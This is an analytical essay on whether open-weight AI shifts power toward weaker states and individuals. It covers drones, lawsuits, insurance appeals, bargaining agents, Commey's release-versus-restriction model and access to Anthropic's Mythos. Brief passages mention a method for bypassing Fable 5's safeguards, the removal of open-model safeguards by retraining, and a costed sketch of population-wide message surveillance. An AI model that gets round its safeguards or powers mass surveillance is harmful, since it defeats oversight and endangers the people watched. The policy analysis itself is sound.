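### What open weights offer a country without an AI industry

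For most governments, the main attraction of open access is that nobody abroad can switch the model off. Claude Fable 5 was switched off after the American order of June 2026. A supplier can also cut off access on its own initiative. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some cloud and AI services after reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Defence ministries elsewhere could see that an American company had made that decision.

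ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that open models are the realistic basis for most countries' cyber defences. The American programmes that share the strongest hacking models are invitation-only and include few organisations in developing countries. Defenders of a hospital in Nairobi or a payment system in Jakarta would therefore have to use whatever was publicly available. Open models won't match the restricted ones, but many attackers will be using open models too.

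A state can run a model for a ministry cheaply, but serving its whole population would be expensive. At OpenAI's ratio of about 1,150 users per H100-equivalent, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would serve about 74,000 people. A country of 50 million would need about 43,000 chips. At Horinger's cost of about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips and the buildings to house them would cost about $3.4 billion. A buyer of Nvidia's more efficient chips might pay less, but people who use agents all day would need far more computing power than OpenAI's average user did in 2025.

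Countries that run open models also depend on foreign suppliers for chips. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Most countries therefore still need American-designed chips, whose export the US government controls. Malaysia had already run into this problem in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced a national system that would use Huawei chips and DeepSeek's models, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Chips that a country has already installed are safer because they keep working if relations with the supplier's country get worse.

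National programmes have mostly adapted other countries' models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model on Meta's and Google's open models, then released one built on Qwen in November 2025. Researchers in the United Arab Emirates also used Qwen to build the reasoning model K2 Think. Both countries got a useful model for far less than it would have cost to train one from scratch, and AI Singapore showed that it could change suppliers.

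Switzerland was more independent, as its public universities trained Apertus from scratch. In September 2025 they published the weights, training data and code, so Swiss researchers can inspect and rebuild the whole model, which they can't do with Qwen. But Apertus was well behind the leading models when it came out. India has concentrated on computing power, and by late 2025 its government was offering researchers and startups subsidised use of about 38,000 chips. That is about a third as many as Huawei has at Horinger, for a country of more than 1.4 billion people.

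### What armies are doing with these models

The strongest armies can use both open and closed models. In December 2025 the US Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's closed Gemini models to its roughly three million staff. Earlier that year, the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's open models. Announcements like these show which models armies are trying, but provide little evidence about how well the systems work in combat.

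Ukraine has the most combat experience with AI, mainly with small models that run on a drone. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact, so the software takes over and follows the target for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report for CSIS, an American think tank, that this raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed per hit falls from almost seven to about 1.3.

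Software like this doesn't need a giant data centre, so it suits a poorer country. But Russia can put it on drones too.

### How Ukraine's early lead in cheap drones shrank

Cheap drones are a good recent example of what happens when both sides of a war can buy the same technology. In 2022 Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers quickly began using ordinary camera drones to find artillery targets and drop grenades. Russia had a bigger army but was slower to see how useful such drones were.

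Russia then adapted. *Meatgrinder*, a May 2023 report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British defence think tank RUSI, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with jamming a major cause. In 2024 Russia became the first to use large numbers of drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which jammers can't affect, and Ukraine copied them. Russia also bought an Iranian design for long-range attack drones and built a factory to make them. On one night in September 2025 it launched 810 drones and decoys, according to Ukraine's air force.

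The contest formula shows how an early lead can turn into a disadvantage. Suppose the larger state starts three times as strong as the smaller one, and *r* is 1.

| Stage | Smaller state's strength | Larger state's strength | Smaller state's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drones | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Only the smaller state uses drones well | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Both double their strength | 2 | 6 | 25% |
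| The larger state triples its strength with more factories | 2 | 9 | 18% |

Ukraine has done better than the last row suggests. Drones make it dangerous to move near the front, which helps the defender, and for most of the war that has been Ukraine. Watling and Reynolds reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Ukraine would probably be in a much worse position without drones, even though Russia has them too.

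The war in Ukraine supports Horowitz's emphasis on organisation. Watling and Reynolds found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, with the rate depending partly on the operators' skill. Ukraine made drone forces a separate branch of its military in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. The weaker state reorganised first, but its lead lasted only a year or two.

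Both armies also depend on Chinese motors, batteries and other parts, and China can restrict their export. Unlike a drone, which is destroyed when it hits its target, an AI model can be copied any number of times. That should let a weak state equip its forces faster, but it also lets a strong one catch up faster.

### Where the gap is closing and where it is growing

Weak states gain most in fields where a small team can do a lot of damage, such as hacking. Rich countries also have more bank accounts, power stations and hospitals connected to the internet, so they have more to lose. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House report cites public accounts that the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. Whoever was responsible, a small state's spy agency could download both. *Who Does Withholding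 Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that releasing a model narrows the gap between actors with many resources and those with fewer, but raises everyone's total capability, so a narrower gap could still mean more damage.

In the wider economy, the evidence suggests that the gap between rich and poor countries is growing. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated the share of working-age people who used generative AI.

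| Countries | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% |

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in half a year, although free models were available everywhere. The estimates cover a short period and rely on Microsoft's own usage data, which it has to adjust for people who use other companies' devices. In relative terms, the gap hardly changed. But if free access were enough to let poor countries catch up, their use should have been growing faster.

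The same figures are encouraging for small, rich, well-organised countries. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked highest, with about 60% or more of working-age people in each using AI. The United States, which builds the leading models, ranked 24th with 28%. This fits Ding's argument that inventing a technology and spreading it are separate achievements, although using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising an industry around AI.

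Open access therefore seems most useful to countries in the middle, which have engineers, reliable electricity and some money for chips but could not have trained a leading model themselves. They can gain on the United States and China in many uses of AI, even while those two pull further ahead in computing power. The poorest countries lack more basic things. About 600 million people in Africa have no electricity at home, and a free model is of little use to them until they get it.

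## Do individuals gain ground on companies and governments?

Zuckerberg's lawyer example compares a world in which one person has a superintelligent lawyer with a world in which everybody does. But most people in a dispute with a company have no lawyer at all, while the company does. Free legal help from AI could change a lot for them, even if the company gets the same AI.

### Testing the lawyer example

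Suppose a landlord with 400 flats wrongly keeps a tenant's $1,500 deposit. A lawyer would charge the tenant $2,000, so without AI she gives up. With a free AI lawyer, she can file a competent claim in an evening. But the landlord has the same AI lawyer and can pay for 100 times as much work.

A court also looks at the facts, so the contest formula needs a term for them here. If the tenant's odds of winning are 9 to 1 when both sides do the same amount of work, they are 9 / 100^*r* to 1 when the landlord does 100 times as much.

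| Tenant's chance of winning | Facts favour her 9 to 1 | Facts evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides do the same work | 90% | 50% |
| Landlord does 100 times as much, *r* = 0.05 | 88% | 44% |
| Landlord does 100 times as much, *r* = 0.5 | 47% | 9% |

If dated photographs of a clean flat settle the dispute, *r* is probably low and the landlord's money makes little difference. If the landlord can wear the tenant down with motions and requests for documents, *r* is higher and she may well lose, even with a good claim. Even then, she has some chance of winning, whereas she had none when she gave up. Zuckerberg's conclusion therefore holds best for small disputes with clear facts, and least for large ones where the parties can always find more to search or argue.

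His example also assumes that the court can keep up with new cases. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a month, and AI raises the number of new cases from 1,000 to 1,200 a month. After a year, 2,400 cases are waiting, so a new one takes 2.4 months longer. After five years, it takes a year longer. The landlord keeps the $1,500 during the wait, while the tenant needs it for her next deposit.

Court rules can matter more than either side's AI. For example, a ten-page limit on each side's argument would lower *r* and help the tenant more than a bigger token budget would. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* makes a similar objection to the essay, arguing that checks and balances depend on due process, enforceable rights and institutions that can constrain each other, and don't appear just because rivals have powerful tools.

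### More lawsuits, with similar results

The best evidence comes from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share of cases with a party who had no lawyer stayed at about 11% for almost two decades, then began to rise in 2024.

| Cases with a self-represented party | Before capable AI | Since |
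|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Dismissed by a judge | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Lost by the self-represented party | 19% | 13% |
| Won by the self-represented party | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The outcomes cover only cases that ended within 180 days. Among those, the success rate hardly changed, but far more people sued. Settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Many settlements give the plaintiff money or another concession, so several hundred more people a quarter may be gaining something. Judges also dismissed twice as many cases, over 2,500 a quarter.

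Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in court complaints. Complaints that seemed to be AI-written cited more law and came more often from first-time filers. They were also dismissed more often (61.1%, compared with 53.6% of the others). This doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case, because people with weak claims may rely on AI most, and careful users may have left no trace for the study to detect.

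Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI caused the surge at all. Household debt was growing, and in 2025 the federal government cut back its consumer protection and civil rights cases, which left more people to sue for themselves. Self-represented filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, by 13% or 42% depending on the years and data used. The recent rise is larger, at 79%, and Shah and Levy found it mainly in types of case where most of the work is writing documents. AI probably explains a good part of the recent rise, but nobody has shown how much.

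Companies have to pay to defend lawsuits that people file without a lawyer, even when the companies win. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports a count by an employers' law firm in which self-represented employment suits rose 49% in 2025. A company facing a $30,000 legal bill has a reason to offer $5,000 to someone with a poor case. That gives individuals some power they didn't have before, whether or not their claims are sound.

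Companies and their lawyers are also producing more. By mid-2025, the average self-represented case had 38% more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in its first 180 days than before AI, and the average case with lawyers had 23% more. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race that uses up judges' time without settling more disputes. Cases were still ending about as quickly as before, but Congress fixes the number of federal judges, and under current guidance they may not use AI to draft opinions.

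Nearly all of the growth came from people who were suing, while the number of defendants without a lawyer fell slightly. In state courts, companies often sue individuals over unpaid debts and win because the person never responds. Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies are using AI for these suits too. Cheaper filing makes smaller debts worth suing over, much as cheaper hacking makes smaller victims worth attacking. An AI lawyer would help the people being sued, but only if they read the notice and decide to contest the case.

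### Appeals against insurers

Health insurance is a more promising area for individuals, because so few of them have been appealing denied claims. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed about 263,000 of those denials, or 0.3%, and won about 34% of the appeals.

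If AI made appeals ten times as common and the weaker new ones halved the overall success rate, patients would still win five times as many appeals as they do now. The insurer's larger budget matters less in an appeal than in a big lawsuit, because the policy and the medical records settle much of the argument.

Patients who go on to an independent reviewer do better still. Healthcare Dive reports that reviewers in New York overturned 38% of the denials that reached them in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, and that the number of appeals also grew. The researchers didn't study the causes. One could be better appeal letters written with AI. Another could be worse denials, since doctors say denials have increased as insurers use more AI to review claims in bulk.

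Claimable, an American startup, uses AI to write appeals for around $50 each. Its co-founder puts its success rate at 80%, according to TIME (2026). This self-reported figure isn't comparable with KFF's one-third, because Claimable handles only certain conditions and presumably attracts patients with good cases. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, offers a similar service free and sends copies to state regulators so they can spot patterns in the denials.

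PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that Claimable has also signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal on behalf of patients whose insurers refused to cover treatment. The drugmaker makes a sale when an appeal succeeds, so some of the power that insurers lose may go to other companies, which will help patients only as long as their interests match the patients'.

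### Complaints, information requests and the limits on them

Public bodies that handle complaints are busier almost everywhere. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, thinks complaints to the office have risen partly because AI tools suggest it to people who ask for help. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received 23% more complaints in early 2026 than a year before and also reports more AI use, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. The figures below come from the European Ombudsman (2026), the Scottish Information Commissioner (2026) and Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*. The Scottish Information Commissioner hears appeals when a public body refuses to release information.

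| | Previous year | Latest year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information appeals in Scotland | 593 | 1,084 | 83% |
| Complaints to the European Ombudsman | 2,264 | 3,490 | 54% |
| Information requests to UK government bodies | 83,041 | 94,526 | 14% |

The Ombudsman's staff opened 492 inquiries in 2025, up 19% from 415, but the number of inquiries per 100 complaints fell from 18 to 14.

Many complaints are justified. England's ombudsman for local government and social care upheld 83% in 2024–25, according to PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) says AI can help people who struggle to organise their case or write in English. In a small sample, it estimated that AI had contributed to as many as 35% of the replies to its first assessments. But it also receives long submissions that cite nonexistent rules and past decisions,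 and heavy users of AI reject the first assessment more often. Some of the worst submissions come from paid representatives, who can take up to 30% of an award. Some submissions ran to about 200 pages in reply to a decision of six to eight pages.

A few heavy users can take up much of an institution's time. In Scotland, two people sent 120 AI-generated appeals in two months, a quarter of the year's increase in appeals. The commissioner closed those cases before investigating them and planned to limit each person to five live appeals, with any others waiting until earlier ones finished, according to Scottish Legal News' *Scottish Information Commissioner plans appeal cap after cases surge*. The limit would not affect most people, and it would stop anyone from using a bigger AI budget to take up more of the commissioner's time. However, it could slow down a journalist or campaigner with six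 good cases.

Fees can also reduce the number of complaints if they are charged to the right people. In April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, while consumers can still complain for free. Complaints in the last quarter of 2025 were 31% lower than a year earlier, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. Other rules changed at the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

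Institutions can also use AI. The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman* reports that one ombudsman uses it to manage a 50% rise in complaints and won't make people declare their own use of it. If institutions can read more cases without judging them less well, individuals will keep more of what they have gained from AI.

### When the other side has the better bargaining agent

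AI agents may soon haggle over prices for people, where one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when one side has a weaker model. In December 2025, agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees beforehand, and nobody could step in once the bargaining began. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best.

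On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once the researchers allowed for the seller's asking price.

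The people who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. This is unsurprising, because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike may be pleased, and in a real market would never see the sale at $65.

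These were small sales among colleagues, and other experiments have found different gaps. In simulated retail sales, buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than buyers with equally capable agents, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models bargained better, and the seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. Individuals deal with companies mostly as buyers, so a better model would help them less than it would help the companies.

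Even a 2% gap gives a retailer far more reason than a household to spend on a better agent. A household that buys $20,000 of goods a year through agents loses $400, so a better agent is worth at most that much to it each year. A retailer with a million such customers, each spending $500 there, gains $10 million and can afford a much better agent.

A stronger model doesn't always get a better price, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the small model GPT-4o-mini bargained aggressively as a buyer and captured more value when it reached a deal, but it reached deals less reliably. More capable models tended to split the gains more evenly. How a developer trains an agent to behave can therefore matter as well as its capability, and an ordinary shopper can't easily check either.

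### Power that comes from being needed

Lawsuits, appeals and haggling take place under rules that somebody else enforces. Governments and employers keep to those rules partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.

Bargaining between workers and employers is the simplest case. Suppose a company earns $1 million a month and its staff go on strike. If the staff do all the work, the company loses $1 million a month and will probably negotiate. If AI agents do 90% of the work and keep running during the strike, the company loses $100,000 a month and can wait. Giving every striker the same AI model wouldn't restore their bargaining power, because the company would still not need most of their labor.

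*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to the state. A government that depends on its citizens to staff its offices needs enough of them to be willing to work for it. As AI takes over those jobs, the government loses less by ignoring people. Elections might continue but decide less, and protests might achieve less because the state can run without the protesters and predict what they will do. This could happen without anyone planning it or breaking a law, through thousands of separate decisions to use AI where it is cheaper or better.

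Soldiers and police are the most important case, since a government that wants to use force against its people needs somebody to carry it out. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's government, and the security forces gathered there didn't attack. Officers can hold back because they doubt an order or have relatives in the crowd, whereas armed machines would do so only if somebody had designed them to.

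Supporters of this argument most often draw a comparison with states that depend on oil revenue. Such a government can pay its army without taxing its citizens much, so it has less reason to listen to them or educate them. Economists call the harm that resource wealth can do the "resource curse". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call the AI version the "intelligence curse", and argue that companies and governments that earn their money from AI lose the incentive to invest in people.

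*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes from the same comparison that if states come to live on taxes from AI companies instead of workers, people should secure their share by law before governments stop needing them. But the paper exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in how they are ruled. People in an AI economy could similarly be comfortable and have hardly any power.

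Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a stable democracy with a working tax system when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained a stable democracy. So citizens don't necessarily lose their influence when a state stops depending on their work. But Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them too.

### Surveillance without many watchers

Watching a whole population used to take a lot of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, and a larger number of informers. The state had to pay and trust those staff, and they still couldn't read everything.

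Suppose a country of 50 million people records everyone's messages and calls, about 20,000 words per person per day. Somebody who reads for eight hours at 240 words a minute gets through the words of about six people, so reading everything would take more than eight million full-time readers. At the $1.25 per million input tokens that Meta charges for private use of Muse Spark 1.3, a model could read it all for about $460 million a year, or $9 per person. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the same reading would cost around $35 million a year later. (This counts a word as one token and leaves out the cost of collecting the data and writing reports.)

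Mistakes would limit such a system less than they limit a bank, because a government that wants people to be afraid doesn't have to investigate each alarm. In a country of 50 million, a model that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day would produce 50,000 false alarms a day, far too many for the police to investigate. The government could still automatically block the flagged people's travel or stop their benefits.

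Open access makes AI surveillance easier for governments that couldn't build powerful models themselves. A company that hosts a model can refuse to serve a government, as Microsoft did when it cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool that would search social media for posts about protests in Western countries and report them to Chinese security services. The tool seemed to run on one of Meta's open Llama models, which OpenAI's ban couldn't block.

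Citizens get much less from the same technology than their government does. They can use a model to search public contracts for corruption, but they can't read the interior minister's messages. The government has both the data and the legal authority to collect it.

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg recognises the danger of government tyranny. His main protection is a private mode for personal agents, in which even the company that runs them can't see what people tell them. That would help keep those conversations private, but it wouldn't prevent surveillance through cameras and payment records, or stop a government from banning the mode. He also wants AI developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair weaknesses before the public gets the finished model. This may be sensible for security, but the state would have the strongest models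 first.

### Can citizens keep their influence?

Zuckerberg thinks people with their own powerful agents will check the power of governments and companies. The insurance appeals show how this can work when an independent reviewer makes the final decision. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No, Zuckerberg, the Future Is Not Just for Individuals*, objects that Zuckerberg's essay treats society as billions of separate individuals. Even with an excellent agent, a citizen is still only one person, and most of the power ordinary people have had over governments came from acting together.

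AI could make it easier for people to act together. Suppose a phone company overcharges 40,000 customers by $30 each. The total is $1.2 million, but few customers would spend a day trying to recover $30. If their AI agents can find each other, compare bills and prepare a joint claim at a cost of $1 per person, the customers have a good reason to act. The same applies to tenants who share a landlord or workers spread across a hundred warehouses.

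Because AI makes campaigns easier to organise, officials who receive 40,000 letters can no longer assume that 40,000 people cared enough to write. Each letter therefore carries less weight. ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from Britain's information regulator, mentions groups that use AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign, and directs officials to the regulator's advice on vexatious requests. A government that monitors messages can also find the organisers early.

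New businesses could protect workers in another way, because employers have to offer more to people who could leave and work for themselves. Zuckerberg expects many more companies with fewer people in each. AI seems to have increased the number of startups, but the extra apps people make with it haven't attracted more users overall, so people who leave a job to start a business may struggle to earn a living from it.

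He also argues that compute will always be limited, so it will make sense to use it for valuable inventions and leave much existing work to people. The logic is sound, but people could have work and still be paid badly. A bookkeeper can charge only up to about what the compute to do the same work would cost. If the compute for an hour's bookkeeping falls from $40 to $4, few customers will pay a bookkeeper more than $4 for that hour, and a bookkeeper who earns that little has hardly any bargaining power.

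The best reply is that votes and legal rights don't depend on having a job. Retired people can't strike, yet governments in many democracies protect their pensions more carefully than almost anything else, because pensioners vote. A population put out of work by AI would be an even larger voting bloc, and it could vote to tax the AI companies.

Supporters of the disempowerment argument can answer that votes count only if officials carry out the result, and that people have often won rights because they could cause trouble. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that nineteenth-century elites in Western Europe extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. But most of those countries didn't take the vote back once the threat of revolution had passed. By then people could defend it through courts, parties and newspapers, and some politicians' careers depended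 on it.

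## Who gains and who loses when access is restricted instead?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model keeps it from hospitals and small firms as well as from criminals. The usual argument for restriction is that delaying access gives defenders time to prepare. Whether this works depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can each get a similar model elsewhere.

### Whom does the delay hold back?

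In Commey's mathematical model, people look for a substitute when a developer withholds an AI model. They might steal the weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access from a reseller or wait for a foreign developer to release something comparable.

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). If the developer releases the model instead, everyone has it at once. But release adds nothing for a group that would have found a substitute by then anyway. It therefore raises a group's expected capability at time *t* by

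*q* × *e*^(−λ*t*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group.

In one example, Commey calculates how much release adds after one year if the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders (*q* = 1). Attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year, an average wait of five years, and defenders at a rate of 1.5 per year, an average wait of eight months. The table also shows the results with the two rates swapped.

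| | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Release adds to attackers | Release adds to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find substitutes faster | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Restriction works as intended when defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, because release would then help attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders. If attackers find substitutes faster, restriction mostly holds back defenders. That could easily happen if the attacker is a spy agency that steals model weights and the defender is a hospital that buys only what its suppliers offer.

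Release can add more to attackers than to defenders, even when attackers' rate is higher, if the model is much more useful for attack. For example, if attackers' rate is 2, defenders' is 0.5, and the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release adds 0.68 to attackers and 0.61 to defenders.

The rates at which an actor could gain access through separate routes add up, so closing one route may achieve little. Suppose a spy agency's rate is 0.5 per year through theft and 1.0 per year through foreign releases. If the developer halves the theft rate by improving its security, the agency's average wait for access rises only from 8 months to 9.6.

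### People who would never look for a substitute

The attackers considered so far are sophisticated and will go to some trouble to get a model. Commey adds opportunistic users, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't steal weights or set up fraudulent accounts. Their rate is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the full *q*, no matter how long the developer would have held the model back.

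When attackers find substitutes faster, release therefore adds 0.82 units of capability for defenders, 0.22 for sophisticated attackers and about 1 for opportunistic users. Comparing these gains requires deciding what each is worth. Suppose one unit lets defenders prevent $10 million of damage and lets sophisticated attackers cause $10 million. Release then prevents about $6 million more damage than it causes, before counting the opportunists, so it is better than restriction only if they would cause less than that. Commey also subtracts a one-time cost for open weights, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be more harmful than expected.

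Safeguards in open-weight models may deter people who act on impulse and give up after the first refusal. This gives developers a reason to include them, even though a skilled user such as a spy agency can quickly remove them by retraining the model. The same safeguards also obstruct some honest security work, so they are worthwhile only if they deter enough misuse to outweigh that harm.

### How much is a head start worth?

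A developer can also give a model to chosen defenders first and release it to everyone later. The head start helps a defender only if it has finished its repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of finishing in time is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

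The table compares two pairs of rates that Commey uses. In the first, defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. In the second, defenders need two years and attackers three months.

| Length of head start | Quick defenders, slow attackers | Slow defenders, quick attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No end date | 72% | 11% |

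Giving chosen defenders a longer period of exclusive access hardly helps the slow ones, because attackers usually find a substitute for the restricted model before those defenders finish their repairs. Extra repair staff would help slow defenders more than extra months of exclusive access. Defenders whom the developer didn't choose get no head start.

### The numbers that nobody has

Commey's full comparison covers four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. All the inputs, including the rates above, are illustrative. With the default inputs, early access narrowly beats open weights with safeguards. Across the 2,048 combinations of inputs Commey tried, open weights with safeguards does best in 44%, early access in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%.

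These percentages depend on which inputs Commey considered plausible, so they are not probabilities. The share for controlled access ranges from 8% with a narrower set of inputs to 32% with a wider one. The results also depend at least as much on the assumed benefits of openness as on who finds substitutes faster.

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to find a good enough substitute
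- how long defenders take, and what it costs them
- how long defenders need to turn access into working protection
- how many people would misuse a model only if it were public, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from having more people involved, and whether attack or defence gets more out of the same capability
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work

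The release lag is a poor proxy for the first two because it measures when a comparable model comes out, and a particular hospital may not start using that model until much later. The mathematical model also treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, which is doubtful now that Chinese developers publish strong models. When Moonshot releases one, attackers and defenders get their substitute on the same day.

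### Who got Claude Mythos?

Claude Mythos is the closest thing to a real trial of early access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

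JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic named as having access to Mythos. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) reported that Bank of America had also been included from the start. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup had access by late April, but senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. The head of Deutsche Bank said everyone was trying to get access, but thought Anthropic was right to limit it for now.

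Banks without Mythos still benefited from other companies' access. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every bank that installs the fix is safer. But these banks couldn't use the model to search their own in-house software for flaws. And if JPMorgan's systems become harder to break into, criminals have more reason to attack other organizations' systems.

On April 16 Anthropic said British banks would get Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Six weeks later they still didn't have it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing but that access seemed to be "caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026).

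OpenAI saw an opportunity and reportedly offered its model GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine large British banks, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster's *UK Banks Denied Access to Mythos AI Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). Payment Expert (2026) reported that George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, also wrote to the European Commission and EU member states to promise support. GPT-5.5-Cyber is the kind of substitute that Commey's model describes, and in this case it was offered to defenders.

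### The American government takes over the guest list

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, which about 200 organisations had at that point.

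Ten days later, a US order barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic understood that the government issued it because of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. According to the company, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the demonstration found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

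After the US order, some early partners, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Security leaders complained that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Two weeks after the order, Anthropic was cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*).

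In mid-July, large British banks still had no date for getting access to Mythos. Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* quotes Harriet Rees, whom the British finance ministry appointed to advise on AI in banking. Rees said that only a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, mainly the British arms of American lenders. The American restrictions had given Britain, a close ally, a reason to consider Chinese suppliers. Rees advised Britain to build its own AI and to form relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China.

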